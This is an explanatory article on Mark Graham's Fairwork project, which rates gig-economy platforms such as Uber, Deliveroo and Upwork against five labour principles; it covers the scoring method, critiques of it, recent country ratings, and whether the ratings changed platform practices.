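# Mark Graham and Fairwork: rating the conditions of platform work

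## Origins of Fairwork and its five principles

Fairwork is a research project that rates companies such as Uber and Deliveroo on how they treat the people who work through their apps. Mark Graham, a geographer at the Oxford Internet Institute, started it in 2018. Researchers in each country collect evidence on the large platforms there and score each one out of ten against five principles: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. They publish the scores as a ranking, hoping that platforms will improve. Oxford now coordinates the project with the WZB Berlin Social Science Center.

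### Platform work and the status of its workers

A digital labour platform is a company, such as Uber, that uses an app or website to match individual workers with customers who pay for their work. Airbnb and eBay do not qualify, since people use them to find a room or a product rather than labour, and Fairwork's *FAQ* also excludes sites that match people with ordinary jobs at an employer. Platform work is either location-based, meaning it is done in person at a particular place, or cloudwork, which is done online from anywhere. Location-based work includes driving, delivery and cleaning, while cloudwork includes translation, design and labelling data for AI. Fairwork sets different detailed requirements for each type. A courier in Johannesburg is covered by South African wage law and faces the risks of South African roads, while a cloudworker's local law and risks could be those of almost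 any country.

Nobody has a good count of these workers, because official statistics mostly miss them. Heeks, Graham and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic evaluation of gig work against decent work standards*, cite a projection of 30 to 40 million active workers in the global South and around 10 million in the North, and warn of a substantial margin of error. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fairer gig work* gives a more recent figure of 84 million worldwide.

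Most platforms class their workers as independent contractors. Contractors typically get no minimum wage, sick pay, holiday pay or right to bargain collectively, however closely the app directs their work, because these protections are usually reserved for employees. It is also unclear whom they could bargain with, since most platforms present themselves as go-betweens rather than employers. Some of these contractors are not very independent in practice. Of the 50 South African platform workers whom Heeks and colleagues' team interviewed, 39 had no income except from a single platform, and the drivers and couriers among them worked an average of 70 hours a week.

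### Graham's research on hidden labour

Graham came to the subject through cloudwork. In *Digital labour and development*, Graham, Hjorth and Lehdonvirta (2017) analysed 61,447 projects completed on one large platform in March 2013 and interviewed 125 workers in the Philippines, Malaysia, Vietnam, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria. Most buyers were in rich countries, and most of the work went to poorer ones, where millions of people could see and undercut each other's rates.

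Some interviewees did well out of this. A former university lecturer in Manila nearly tripled his salary. Others found out how insecure their position was. A Vietnamese woman left a bank for data entry at $8 an hour, four times her old pay. Her client cut the rate to $6 and then ended the contract without warning. She took another job at $4 because she felt unable to ask for more. A student in Kuala Lumpur bid $15 for a writing task but lost it to a freelancer with better reviews who had asked for $23. That freelancer then offered the student the same task for $3.50. The researchers chose these cases to show a range of experience, so they don't show how common each outcome is.

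Graham concluded from the research that customers at the end of such a chain cannot see the people in it. He wrote in *A FairWork Foundation* (March 2017) that the user of a digital product or an algorithm has "no way to know whether an exhausted worker is behind it". The labour behind a page of search results is even harder to trace than the labour behind a bag of coffee, and many users don't suspect that search results involve any.

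He has since made the same argument about AI in a book. *Feeding the Machine*, which he wrote with James Muldoon and Callum Cant, describes AI as an "extraction machine" that runs on human labour and collective intelligence. *The Hidden Human Cost of AI*, an Oxford Internet Institute interview about the book, gives the examples of people who label images so that a car can tell a traffic light from a street sign, and people who train the models behind ChatGPT. Fairwork's later move into AI supply chains fits its origins, because the 2017 proposal was already about the workers behind Google and Facebook, before drivers and couriers were included.

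### Why publicity

Graham's 2017 article with Hjorth and Lehdonvirta ended with four ways to improve platform work: certification, organising workers, regulation, and democratic control of the platforms. Regulation and organising looked especially hard. When the client, platform and worker are in three different countries, it is unclear whose labour law applies. Striking is difficult because most cloudworkers don't know each other and clients can replace them overnight. Many of the interviewees described other workers as competitors rather than colleagues.

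These arguments are good for cloudwork but weaker for location-based work, which Fairwork rated first. Delivery riders share a city and a legal system, and Heeks and colleagues list successes for law and campaigning by 2020, including minimum pay for ride-hailing in New York and a French ruling that reclassified some gig workers as employees, though they considered such wins rare. Graham, Woodcock and colleagues (2020), in *The Fairwork Foundation*, give another reason that does apply to riders, which is that workers are reluctant to speak up because a platform can deactivate their accounts. So the founders relied on publicity, reputation and consumer power instead. They did not give up on unions, though, since one of the five principles is that platforms should negotiate with them.

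They had two models. Fairtrade organisations check coffee, chocolate and banana producers against a set of standards, and a label on the packet tells the shopper that the product passed. London's Living Wage campaign persuaded employers to pay enough for a basic but decent life in the city, which is more than the legal minimum, and to take public credit for it. Heeks and colleagues count more than 400 social and environmental standards and certification schemes of this general kind, and say that none covered the gig economy by 2018. (The nearest thing was Fair Crowd Work, a site on which German, Austrian and Swedish labour organisations reviewed online platforms.)

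Graham's first plan resembled Fairtrade. Companies that buy digital work would pay a licence fee, show that everyone in their supply chain earned a living wage and had social protection, and display a FairWork mark. An additional premium would fund workers' projects, worker-owned platforms, and a rating that workers could carry from one platform to another. "FairWiki" would let anyone post evidence against companies that refused to take part.

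Less than a year later, the target had changed. Graham (2018), in *Towards a Fairer Platform Economy*, described the task as "figuring out how to certify online labour platforms" and did not mention the firms that buy the work. By 2019 the team was also scoring every major platform in a place, whether or not the platform cooperated, and giving a point only where it had clear evidence. This broke with both models. A coffee company that fails Fairtrade's standards sells its coffee without the label, and few shoppers notice, whereas a platform that ignores Fairwork can end up at the bottom of a published table.

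### How the five principles came about

To set a standard for their ratings, the founders started from "decent work", an idea launched in 1999 by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. It means roughly productive work with a fair income, security, social protection and a say in decisions, on equal terms for women and men. The ILO later divided it into eleven elements, from adequate earnings to social dialogue. Heeks and colleagues found this list broad and hard to turn into a measurement. It also dated from before companies managed workers through apps, so it had no obvious place for management by algorithm, the use of workers' data, or disputes over who counts as an employee.

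They therefore compared six existing documents. Two were general labour codes that had already boiled the ILO's standards down: the Base Code of the Ethical Trading Initiative, and SA8000, a workplace certification scheme. The other four dealt with platforms:

- the Frankfurt Declaration on Platform-Based Work, which North American and European unions signed
- the Fair Crowd Work reviews
- a voluntary code of conduct from the German crowdsourcing company Testbirds
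- a 2017 survey of the literature by Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester

The team had a stake in some of the six it read. Heeks helped found Fairwork, and Six Silberman, a co-author of the 2020 paper, worked at IG Metall, a German union that was a partner in Fair Crowd Work.

The comparison produced eight themes: pay, conditions, contracts, communication, management, governance, use of data, and representation. During 2018 the team put them to workers' representatives, platforms, officials and civil society groups at workshops in Geneva, Bangalore and Johannesburg; the 2020 paper also lists one in Berlin. The ILO and the UN's trade and development body co-hosted the Geneva meeting. At some point in this process, the team added equality as a ninth theme and replaced governance with accountability.

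Fairwork then reduced its nine principles to five. A notice on its site explained that pay, conditions, contracts and representation would stay as they were, while management, equality, communication, accountability and use of data would merge into a single principle called "governance". Fairwork merged these five topics because workers in the field research and participants at the workshops had put much less emphasis on each of them than on the other four. Every principle carries two points, so the five topics would have had ten points out of eighteen as separate principles, but shared two out of ten after the merger. The merger reflects what people said they cared about, but it also means that algorithms and data, two of the issues for which the team had gone beyond the ILO, have to share two points with discipline, communication and discrimination. The principle was still called "governance"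 when Graham, Woodcock and colleagues (2019), in *The Fairwork Foundation*, presented the scheme at a Berlin conference, but it had become "management" in the journal version a year later.

The current wording, from Fairwork's *Principles*, comes to this:

- Fair pay: workers should earn a decent income where they live, after work-related costs and counting all active hours (waiting and travel between jobs as well as the tasks themselves). They should get their money on time and for all the work they complete.
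- Fair conditions: platforms should protect workers from the basic risks of the job and take active steps to safeguard their health and safety.
- Fair contracts: terms should be clear, short and always available to the worker. The contract should come under local law, should name the party that the worker is dealing with, and should not unreasonably exclude the platform's liability.
- Fair management: workers should learn the reasons for decisions that affect them, such as the closing of an account, and be able to appeal. Algorithms should be transparent and lead to equitable results, and a written policy should ensure equity in how the platform treats people.
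- Fair representation: workers should have a documented way to make their voice heard and the right to organise, and platforms should be ready to negotiate with their collective bodies.

All five principles apply whatever a worker's legal status. Fairwork rates the conditions workers have in practice, so a platform cannot exempt itself by saying that its drivers are self-employed contractors.

The principles are broad, and most of the concrete requirements are in the two thresholds under each, one basic and one more demanding. Both general labour codes call for a living wage, as Graham's 2017 proposal had, but the founders set the first pay thresholds lower. The basic one required only the local minimum wage before costs, and the more demanding one required it after costs.

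### Pilots, money and partners

The team first tried the scheme in Cape Town and Johannesburg, South Africa, and in Bangalore, India. Both countries had many platform workers and little regulation of them. South Africa also appealed because nearly all of its main platforms dated from 2013 or later, and the researchers guessed that young companies would be easier to influence. They rated only location-based platforms there, because cloudwork companies such as Upwork had no local managers to talk to. The first league tables, for South Africa and Bangalore, came out on 25 March 2019.

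The people who developed the five principles came mostly from universities in Britain and South Africa. The 2020 paper has ten authors, including Graham, Heeks, the sociologist Jamie Woodcock, the Oxford lawyer Sandra Fredman, Jean-Paul Van Belle and Paul Mungai of the University of Cape Town, and Darcy du Toit and Abigail Osiki of the University of the Western Cape.

Most of the funding was public. In his 2018 announcement, Graham credited Germany's development ministry, the BMZ, with funding the first year and a half. The version of the post on the project's own site (Fairwork, 2018) instead credited GIZ, the German development agency, which finances the project on the ministry's commission. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council supported the research in the 2020 paper. A European grant, which ran from November 2019 to October 2021 according to CORDIS's *FAIRWORK* report, funded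 the extension of the ratings to Berlin and London. The Ford Foundation has also contributed. The licence fees proposed in the 2017 plan did not fund these early ratings, so the platforms under review were not paying for them.

The WZB, now one of Fairwork's two coordinating institutes, appears from dated documents to have joined in 2020, two years after the project began. None of the eight authors listed on the 2019 conference paper, or of the ten listed in 2020, gives the WZB as an affiliation. When Fairwork (2020) published its first German ratings, Oxford's partner was the Technical University of Berlin, and the WZB was among the institutions thanked for their support. The earliest dated evidence of a joint lead is a job advertisement of 2 November 2020, Fairwork's *Join our team* (2020), which announced that Oxford had "partnered with WZB" to set up a secretariat in Berlin under Graham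 and the WZB sociologist Martin Krzywdzinski. Informal contact may go back further, but the project's principles and first ratings were already public when the WZB joined.

By the time of that advertisement, Fairwork was working in eleven places, including Brazil, Indonesia, Egypt and Bangladesh. Fairwork's *About* page now lists national rankings in 38 countries, and the Oxford Internet Institute counts 716 company ratings in 40 countries since 2018.

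## How a platform is scored out of ten

A platform's score depends on how many of ten thresholds it demonstrably meets. Each principle has two thresholds. According to Fairwork's *How can we measure whether gig work is fair work?*, the first is a floor below which working conditions should not fall, and the second is a "more aspirational target".

### The ten thresholds

The table condenses Fairwork's *Location-based Platform Work Principles* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024. A platform must meet every requirement within a threshold to get the point, except in 5.2, where meeting one of the two requirements is enough.

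| Principle | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | **1.1** Workers earn at least the local minimum wage for their active hours, after costs. The platform pays on time and in full. | **1.2** Workers earn at least a local living wage for their active hours, after costs. |
| Conditions | **2.1** The platform provides safety equipment and training at no extra cost to workers, supports people who work alone, and takes steps so that an accident or illness caused by the work does not cost them heavily. | **2.2** The platform takes meaningful steps towards social protection, such as sick pay. A long absence does not harm a worker's standing, and the pay system does not encourage excessive risks. |
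| Contracts | **3.1** The contract names the party that the worker is dealing with, comes under local law, and is clear and always available. Workers consent to it. The platform has a written data protection policy. | **3.2** Workers get notice of changes. The contract does not exclude liability for negligence or block legal redress. The platform monitors its subcontractors and explains any algorithms that set prices, ratings or jobs. |
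| Management | **4.1** Workers can reach a human being and can appeal against low ratings, missing pay, penalties and deactivation, even after losing access to the app. Complaining does not count against them. | **4.2** The platform has an effective anti-discrimination policy, removes barriers to under-represented groups, and makes sure that its algorithms and customers do not disadvantage them. |
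| Representation | **5.1** Workers have a documented and safe way to speak collectively. The platform states in writing that it will recognise and bargain with an independent workers' body, and does not obstruct organising. | **5.2** Workers have a meaningful role in governing the platform, or the platform publicly recognises an independent workers' body, works council or union. |

Costs include fuel, repairs, vehicle insurance, tolls and supplies, but not the commute, taxes, social security contributions or health insurance. If a collective agreement for the sector sets a higher wage than the legal minimum or the living wage, the platform has to match the agreement. Where nobody has calculated a living wage, Fairwork estimates one with the Anker method, a standard procedure used by the Global Living Wage Coalition.

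In the first South African ratings, two delivery platforms fell below the minimum wage once the team converted weekly pay before costs into net pay per hour. Weekly pay before costs was well above the minimum on all seven platforms, but Heeks and colleagues found that costs took about 55% of a car driver's gross pay and 35% of a courier's, and that many drivers and couriers worked far more than the legal 45-hour week.

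Cloudwork platforms have their own ten thresholds, because no single country's wages, risks and laws apply to all their workers. Under Fairwork's *Cloudwork (Online Work) Principles* (2024), a platform earns the first pay point by making sure that clients cannot avoid paying for completed work and that the money arrives on time. It earns the second if workers make at least the minimum wage where they live, after costs such as platform fees. There is no point for paying a living wage. Cloudworkers can spend much of their day applying for jobs, so the first conditions point requires a platform to reduce unpaid searching by managing the supply of workers or the allocation of tasks.

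Many cloudworkers earn a fixed sum per task, so Fairwork converts the hourly minimum wage into a minimum rate per task. It takes the average number of tasks that workers complete in an hour, divides it by 1.2 to allow for less experienced people, and divides the minimum wage by the result. If workers average 12 labelled images an hour and the minimum wage is 9, Fairwork assumes 10 images an hour and the platform must pay at least 0.90 per image. The platform must show that at least 85% of its workers earn more than this on every type of task. Fairwork allows the other 15% to fall short because someone who takes an hour to submit a task has not necessarily worked for the whole hour.

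### From choosing platforms to publication

A rating cycle begins with choosing which platforms to rate. In South Africa, Heeks and colleagues picked the largest, judged by the size of their operations, their social media activity and how visible their brands were in the street, then placed an order with each one to check that it was running. For its latest cloudwork ratings, Fairwork (2025) chose 16 platforms, some for their global reach (Upwork, Amazon Mechanical Turk), some because they lead regional markets, and others because they specialise in a field such as translation or academic research.

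According to Fairwork, the country team next does desk research. It collects each platform's contracts, terms and published policies, examines its website and app, and looks for past or current disputes. It then asks managers for an interview and for evidence on each principle. Some managers use the meeting to ask what they would have to change to get more points. If managers refuse to take part, the team relies on its desk research and on information from workers.

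The team also interviews 6 to 10 workers on each location-based platform. Researchers find them by ordering a ride, by walking up to couriers at their usual waiting spots, and through Facebook, WhatsApp and Reddit groups or other interviewees. They pay the workers for their time and keep their answers confidential. In South Africa they also asked to see earnings records and messages from management. They interviewed between 3 and 11 workers per platform there, with the fewest at Wumdrop, a parcel service, and the most at Uber and Uber Eats. On two platforms the team ran out of workers to contact. For cloudwork, Fairwork mostly uses surveys and aims for at least 10 workers on each continent where the platform operates. Sometimes it advertises the survey on the platform as a paid job.

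The South African team then sent provisional scores to all seven platforms, and the five that had cooperated replied with more evidence. Platforms can also earn credit at this stage by changing their policies. Heeks and colleagues noticed an element of "gamification" in one manager's efforts to raise his company's score.

Fairwork's central team in Oxford and two people from other countries' teams review the country team's scores, partly to keep standards consistent. Companies can then read the findings and comment before publication, and the 2025 cloudwork report has an appendix for their comments. Deliveroo (2023) still called that year's UK report "full of inaccuracies", and Fairwork (2023) published a rejoinder six weeks later. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre asked all 12 rated companies to respond to the report, but its *UK* page shows replies only from Deliveroo, Amazon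 and Free Now.

A published score is valid for twelve months, after which Fairwork or the platform can start a reappraisal. Anyone who thinks a score is wrong can send in evidence anonymously.

### What counts as evidence

Fairwork awards a point only if there is clear evidence for it, and awards the second point under a principle only if the platform has earned the first. A platform can therefore miss a point because it fails the threshold, because nobody could show that it passes, or because it passes the second threshold but did not earn the first point.

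The rule on evidence gives Fairwork some leverage over companies. *Improving working conditions in the digital economy*, a case study by EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, points out that a company has a reason to cooperate because withholding its records risks the same zero as having bad conditions.

Some platforms only introduce workers to customers and do not set the terms between them. For these platforms, Fairwork looks at what they do control, such as their policies, public statements and app design, and assesses whether they have taken appropriate steps.

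A platform that is responsible for paying its workers can give evidence on pay either as a documented policy which ensures that all of them receive the required wage after costs, or as summary statistics on earnings and costs. Under the thresholds that Fairwork (2021) introduced, the platform gave these statistics in a table covering any three months of the past year. The table showed the percentage of its part-time, full-time and overtime workers who earned less than the minimum wage, up to one and a half times the minimum, up to twice the minimum, or more. The platform also estimated workers' costs, which the team checked in worker interviews.

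Interviews cannot replace this evidence. Graham and colleagues explain that interviews about pay "can only be used to take points away from a platform". One courier with reliable records of pay below the minimum wage is enough to refute the claim that every worker earns at least that much, but eight couriers who earn more do not prove it. If a tenth of a platform's couriers earned too little, the team would miss all of them 43% of the time, even if it could pick eight couriers at random. Interviews can do more under the fair conditions principle, where the issue is often whether a policy exists. A few workers can confirm that the platform gave them training and a reflective jacket.

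### A worked scorecard

A hypothetical courier receives 480 for a week in which she spends 30 hours delivering and 10 waiting for orders. She spends 100 on fuel and other costs, which leaves 380, or 9.50 for each of her 40 active hours. The local minimum wage is 9 an hour and the living wage is 11. In this example, the platform pays on time and has documents showing the same result for all its couriers.

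The platform meets threshold 1.1, since 9.50 is more than 9, but misses 1.2. To reach the living wage, it would have to pay her 540 for the same week. If Fairwork counted only the 30 hours of delivering and not the waiting time, her net pay would be 12.67 an hour and the platform would get both points.

The platform would also have earned both pay points under the thresholds that Fairwork (2019) used for the 2020 ratings, even with the hours counted in the same way. Both points then required only the minimum wage, so her 12 an hour before costs would have earned the first and her 9.50 after costs the second. The older test was also easier because a platform that submitted statistics could pass based on its workers' mean earnings, so high pay for some couriers could offset low pay for others.

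Suppose the rest of the evidence comes out like this:

| Threshold | Finding | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Minimum wage | Couriers net 9.50 an hour against 9 | Yes | 1 |
| 1.2 Living wage | Couriers net 9.50 an hour against 11 | No | 0 |
| 2.1 Basic safety | Free equipment and training, a support line, accident insurance | Yes | 1 |
| 2.2 Safety net | No sick pay or other social protection | No | 0 |
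| 3.1 Clear terms | Local, readable contract, always in the app; written data policy | Yes | 1 |
| 3.2 Fair terms | Notice of changes, fair liability clauses, published pay formula, no subcontractors | Yes | 1 |
| 4.1 Due process | Appeals process exists, but deactivated couriers cannot use it | No | 0 |
| 4.2 Equity | Effective policy and practical measures against discrimination | Yes | 0 |
| 5.1 Worker voice | Managers gave no evidence, and the team found none | Not shown | 0 |
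| 5.2 Democratic governance | No recognised union and no role for workers in governance | No | 0 |

The platform meets five thresholds but scores four, because its work against discrimination earns no point unless it also meets 4.1. It failed 4.1 on one of four requirements. If it opened its appeals process to deactivated couriers, its score would rise from four to six. The zero for 5.1 is weaker evidence against the platform than the zero for 4.1, where the team found a fault, but the total doesn't distinguish between them.

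### Objections to the method

Six to ten interviewees are very few for a platform with thousands of workers. Fairwork replies that it uses interviews to learn whether problems exist and how policies work in practice, not how common the problems are. That is a good answer when the interviews uncover a fault, but it is less convincing when they uncover none and the platform gets its point, since a handful of workers can easily miss a problem that affects a minority. The workers a platform has treated worst may also be impossible to find. Heeks and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reach workers who had permanently lost their accounts, who would know most about whether appeals work. They asked interviewees about acquaintances instead. Ten gave examples, and all ten thought the worker had been at fault.

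The evidence rule also favours platforms that cooperate and are good at writing policies. Fairwork partly acknowledges this, stating that a missing point does not necessarily mean the platform breaks the principle, and it checks what managers say against workers' accounts. A low score for a company that refused to talk still partly reflects that refusal, so anyone using the score needs to know whether the company took part.

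Under the 2018 and 2019 thresholds, a platform with no workers' body could earn the second representation point by signing a statement that it was willing to recognise a union. One South African platform did so, and Heeks and colleagues themselves called the commitment "somewhat hypothetical". Fairwork has since closed this gap. Such a statement is now only one of the requirements for the first representation point (5.1), and the second (5.2) requires actual recognition or a real role for workers in running the platform. Documents still matter a lot elsewhere in the scoring, especially on contracts and appeals.

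Another complaint is that every threshold counts the same, so a living wage adds no more to the score than a readable contract. Fairwork replies that the five principles already reflect the priorities of its early workshops. It also publishes the points for each principle, so readers can apply their own weights. But the workshop ratings helped decide which principles to keep, and they don't show that the two points for pay should count the same as the two for contracts. Fairwork itself gave pay more weight when it decided to let high-scoring platforms use its logo. Heeks and colleagues report that a platform needed at least seven points, including both for pay.

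Ten thresholds also leave things out. EU-OSHA warns that they can obscure details about safety and suggests separate safety measures to accompany the ratings. Latif (2026) makes a broader criticism in *Decent Work Standards and Non-Conventional Work*, which surveyed 52 experienced online freelancers in Kenya and interviewed 20 of them. The freelancers rated their safety and skill development fairly well but had unsteady incomes and little protection. Latif argues that benchmarks such as Fairwork's cover conditions within platform work but do not show whether those conditions last or whether a worker can build a secure livelihood on them. Heeks and colleagues had already accepted some of this and suggested adding context about long-term job security. They also noted that Fairwork does not rate ordinary taxi or cleaning firms, so its scores cannot show whether platform work is better or worse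 than the work it replaces.

The thresholds for location-based work have had five versions since 2018. The version that Fairwork (2018) used for the first ratings let a platform earn point 4.2 through either equity or proper consent for the use of data. The 2019 version dropped the data option because the workers interviewed cared much more about equity. In 2021 Fairwork moved the minimum wage after costs from the second pay point to the first, and made the living wage the second. New versions followed in September 2022 and October 2024.

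A platform can lose a point simply because Fairwork reorders its thresholds. Under fair conditions, the earlier cloudwork thresholds put protection from health and safety risks first and protection from overwork second, but the two have since swapped places. A platform that protects its workers from disturbing content but lets far too many of them compete for the same jobs would have earned a point under the old order and gets none now.

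Fairwork argues that its standards should keep up with what it learns from workers. Country teams propose changes after each round of ratings, and Fairwork votes on them internally. Fieldwork that has already begun continues under the old version. For the latest cloudwork revision, Fairwork (2024) also collected feedback from platform managers, workers and officials, and had experts from its network review the proposals. These are reasonable grounds for changing the thresholds, but they don't make scores from different years comparable. The invented courier platform, for example, would have lost a point between 2020 and 2021 without cutting anyone's pay.

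Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. Heeks and colleagues expected in 2021 that the scores would make these possible, but Fairwork now advises against comparing platforms across borders, because minimum standards, risks and norms differ and each country team takes them into account. If the courier earned the same 9.50 in a country with a minimum wage of 10, her platform would get no pay points. Fairwork still calculates worldwide averages, which EU-OSHA cites, although they combine points earned against different national minimums. The living-wage point should be easier to compare than the others, since it depends on the local cost of a decent life rather than on the legal minimum wage.

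## What the published ratings found and whether they changed platforms

Most rated platforms cannot show that their workers earn at least the minimum wage. For its 2025 cloudwork ratings, Fairwork examined 16 platforms and found enough evidence that workers earn the minimum wage after costs on four of them: ComeUp, Elharefa, Terawork and Translated. Scores ranged from zero to eight, and half of the platforms got two points or fewer. Upwork got one point and Amazon Mechanical Turk got zero. Recent country ratings are mostly worse.

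| Ratings | Platforms | Scores | Platforms with the minimum-wage point | Platforms with any point for representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudwork 2025 | 16 | 0 to 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Germany 2026 | 7 | 0 to 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Brazil 2025 | 10 | 0 to 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Thailand 2025 | 7 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 0 |

Platforms did worst on representation in all four, though it tied with conditions in Thailand and with conditions, contracts and management in Brazil. None of these 40 ratings included the second representation point, which covers worker governance and dealings with unions.

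Fairwork (2026) published the German ratings in June 2026. The findings add up to seven points for the grocery delivery platform Flink, one for the cleaning platform Helpling, and none for Bolt, Lieferando, Uber, Uber Eats and Wolt. Flink missed only the living wage point and both representation points.

In Brazil, Fairwork's team interviewed 88 workers in 26 cities. The ride-hailing app InDrive and the tutoring site Superprof each got one point, for pay, and both let workers set their own prices. Fairwork (2025) also describes debt as a growing problem. Some drivers and couriers start the day with a negative balance because the firm that rents them a car or motorcycle takes its fee from their platform account. Platforms also charge couriers for orders lost in accidents or thefts, and some offer them loans.

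Fairwork (2025) gave six of the seven Thai platforms a point for contracts, but none scored more than two in total. Location-based platforms can score higher, though. In the latest Colombian ratings, Fairwork (2026) gave eight points to Hogarú, a cleaning platform, and five to Cabify, while InDrive, Rappi and Uber got zero.

### Scores over time

Cloudwork scores have improved since the previous ratings in 2023. ComeUp's score rose from five to eight and Elharefa's from one to eight. Seven platforms now have the point for health and safety, up from two, and six have the first representation point, also up from two.

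In Germany, by contrast, scores have fallen. Lieferando and Wolt each scored seven out of ten in 2021, according to Brave New Europe's *Uber and FreeNow rated just 1 out of 10*, and neither earned a point in 2026. Fairwork (2025) had already reported a decline on every principle since the 2020 and 2021 ratings. Tougher thresholds probably explain some of the decline, but changes to the pay thresholds could lower a platform's score by two points at most. Fairwork also blames the spread of subcontracting in food delivery, which often leaves riders without a contract they can consult or a working appeals process. Patrick Feuerstein, who manages the German ratings, told *Die Tageszeitung* that all transparency disappears inside the subcontractors, according to a headline on Fairwork's press page.

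Platforms in Brazil made or planned changes after their first scores. Agência Brasil's *Online platforms fail test on decent work in Brazil* (2022) reported two points each for the delivery company iFood and the ride-hailing company 99, and one for Uber. Fairwork then recorded that iFood had written illustrated terms, promised riders 30 days' notice of changes and set up a "Riders' Forum", while 99 planned a new policy on closing accounts. All three companies scored zero in 2025. iFood may have kept its reforms and still scored zero, because the thresholds had changed and it may have missed other requirements. But the reforms were not enough to meet the basic standard on contracts or representation.

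### How a score is meant to put pressure on a platform

A low score changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. Fairwork's *Impact* sets out four routes, through consumers, companies, workers and policymakers.

Consumers can look up local platforms in an online tool called "Choose Fairness". Fairwork believes that many will pick the better-scoring company, and its surveys in London, São Paulo and Bogotá found support for stronger regulation of digital work. But that support is not evidence that people switch apps when they see a score. Often they have no better option. In Brazil, for example, iFood and Rappi both have a score of zero.

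Since 2021, organisations have been able to sign the Fairwork Pledge at one of two levels. A "Supporter" publicly backs fairer platform work and tells its staff about the ratings. A "Partner" also changes its own practice, for example by using better-rated platforms when it can. Fairwork counts 77 signatories. The best known is McDonald's Germany, which joined in 2024. It has more than 1,400 restaurants, and all the major platforms deliver its food.

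Lieferando, Uber Eats and Wolt all scored zero in 2026, so the ratings give McDonald's no reason to prefer one of them. A customer of that size could have real influence, but it would have to demand changes from the delivery companies it already uses. The pledge is more practical for buyers of online work. Fairwork suggests that charities commit to platforms with at least seven points, and five of the 16 cloudwork platforms qualify.

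Direct talks with managers have produced the most visible results. Since 2023 Fairwork has held events for 32 managers from 31 platforms, and in 2024 it set up the Fairwork Cloudwork Initiative, a working group in which seven cloudwork companies regularly discuss the principles with researchers. These seven averaged 6.6 points in the 2025 ratings, compared with 1.2 for the other nine platforms. It is unclear how much of the gap the talks caused, because companies that already treated workers better may have been keener to join, and companies that cooperate can supply more evidence.

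Workers' organisations can use the ratings in their own campaigns. Fairwork invites unions to a workshop at the start of each rating cycle and has helped bring together workers' groups in Africa and Peru. When drivers in South Africa's Western Cape held a three-day strike in 2024, some carried posters illustrating the Fairwork principles. The posters are evidence that those drivers found the principles useful, but they don't show that Fairwork caused the strike, since the drivers had their own grievances against Bolt, Uber and inDrive.

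### From request to new policy, and from research to law

The Italian translation company Translated deleted a passage from its website's FAQ that encouraged recent graduates to gain experience by volunteering. The company saw this as a way to learn through solidarity work, but Fairwork explained that readers could take it as an invitation to work for free. Fairwork recorded the small change under the threshold on overwork and unpaid labour, and Translated wrote in its printed comment that Fairwork had prompted it. Translated was already a high scorer, with eight points in both 2023 and 2025.

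Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance marketplace, changed far more. Its managers joined the working group and made 14 changes to the company's terms in regular conversation with the researchers. The terms now require pay above the local minimum wage. Clients also have to estimate how long a job will take, so freelancers can work out the hourly rate before accepting. Other new clauses give freelancers the right to redo rejected work, an appeals process and 30 days' notice of changes.

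These clauses raised Elharefa's score from one point to eight, but nobody had yet shown that they worked. Fairwork warns that someone must check how the company applies them, and a complaint in the same report is a good reason to do so. A student who freelances on Elharefa says it has no effective way of resolving disputes, though he may have been describing the period before the new terms.

Fairwork surveyed 776 cloudworkers in 100 countries. It found that 31% had experienced non-payment and 40% did not know of any appeals process, although half of the platforms had earned the point for having one. The percentages combine workers from good and bad platforms, but Fairwork acknowledges that payment problems were also significant on some platforms that had rules against them.

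Fairwork's influence on law is harder to establish. Its Indian team "engaged closely" on the state of Rajasthan's 2023 act for the registration and welfare of gig workers, which Fairwork calls the first Indian legislation to give these workers a social safety net. The team later joined consultations on similar legislation in Karnataka. Fairwork does not identify any clause in the Rajasthan act that came from its researchers, and it concedes that politics makes it difficult to trace policy directly to research. The team appears to have taken part in making the law, along with others who may have had more influence.

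Fairwork has better evidence that politicians use its ratings. A committee of the Berlin parliament cited them when it questioned delivery companies, whose representatives had to respond to their scores in public. A parliamentary committee can raise the scores with companies that would not reply to a researcher. In March 2026, an official report for Brazil's presidency cited Fairwork's data as evidence that the big platforms fall short of decent work. Neither example shows that a law changed.

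### Counting the changes

Fairwork reports that 88 companies have agreed to make 443 changes as a result of its work:

| Principle | Changes | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 65 | 15% |
| Conditions | 101 | 23% |
| Contracts | 100 | 23% |
| Management | 140 | 32% |
| Representation | 37 | 8% |

More than half of the changes concern contracts and management, where a company can often improve by rewriting a document or procedure. Changes to pay and representation, which require a company to spend money or give up some control, are much rarer. If the Oxford Internet Institute's count of 716 companies includes no duplicates, about one in eight has agreed to change something.

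The total gives every change equal weight, so only the list of changes shows what a platform did for its workers. Elharefa's minimum-wage rule counts as one change, and so does ComeUp's redesign of its homepage, which the company expected to bring in more orders. Remotasks, a data-work platform owned by Scale AI, made 11 of the 56 changes counted in the 2025 cloudwork ratings but scored only two points.

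Fairwork also estimates that those 56 changes will affect over two million workers. This is best read as an upper limit, because Fairwork added up all the workers registered on the eight platforms that made the changes. Many people register on a platform and never get work there, and others register on several, such as a Kenyan freelancer in the same report who uses Fiverr, Upwork and others. The estimate also counts everyone on a platform as affected by an edit to a help page, whether or not it makes any difference to them. Elharefa, which made the most changes, has only about 40,000 registered workers, or 2% of the total.

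No published study seems to compare rated platforms with similar unrated ones. Such a study would need to track pay, account closures or accidents in both groups, before and after the first score. Without one, it is hard to separate Fairwork's influence from strikes, court rulings, competition for workers or a company's existing plans. Translated's account of its deleted passage is convincing because the company itself names the cause, but this kind of evidence exists for only a few changes.

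### Protests at a high-scoring platform

Urban Company, an Indian platform for beauty treatments and other services at home, came top of Fairwork's 2020 ratings for India. Arya (2021) pointed out in *Beauty and the Fair Pay* that ten months later, about a hundred of its beauticians marched in protest at their treatment and unsafe conditions. The company then cut its commission.

In December 2021, Urban Company's workers protested again. According to Fairwork's *Urban Company workers in India on strike*, a new scheme asked beauticians to pay 2,000 to 3,000 rupees upfront for guaranteed jobs and to complete a set number each week. Those who did not would lose access to weekday work. The company took four alleged protest leaders to court. It told Fairwork that workers on these plans could still work all week, and that it had gone to court to clear its premises after talks failed. Fairwork could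 not verify these details with workers.

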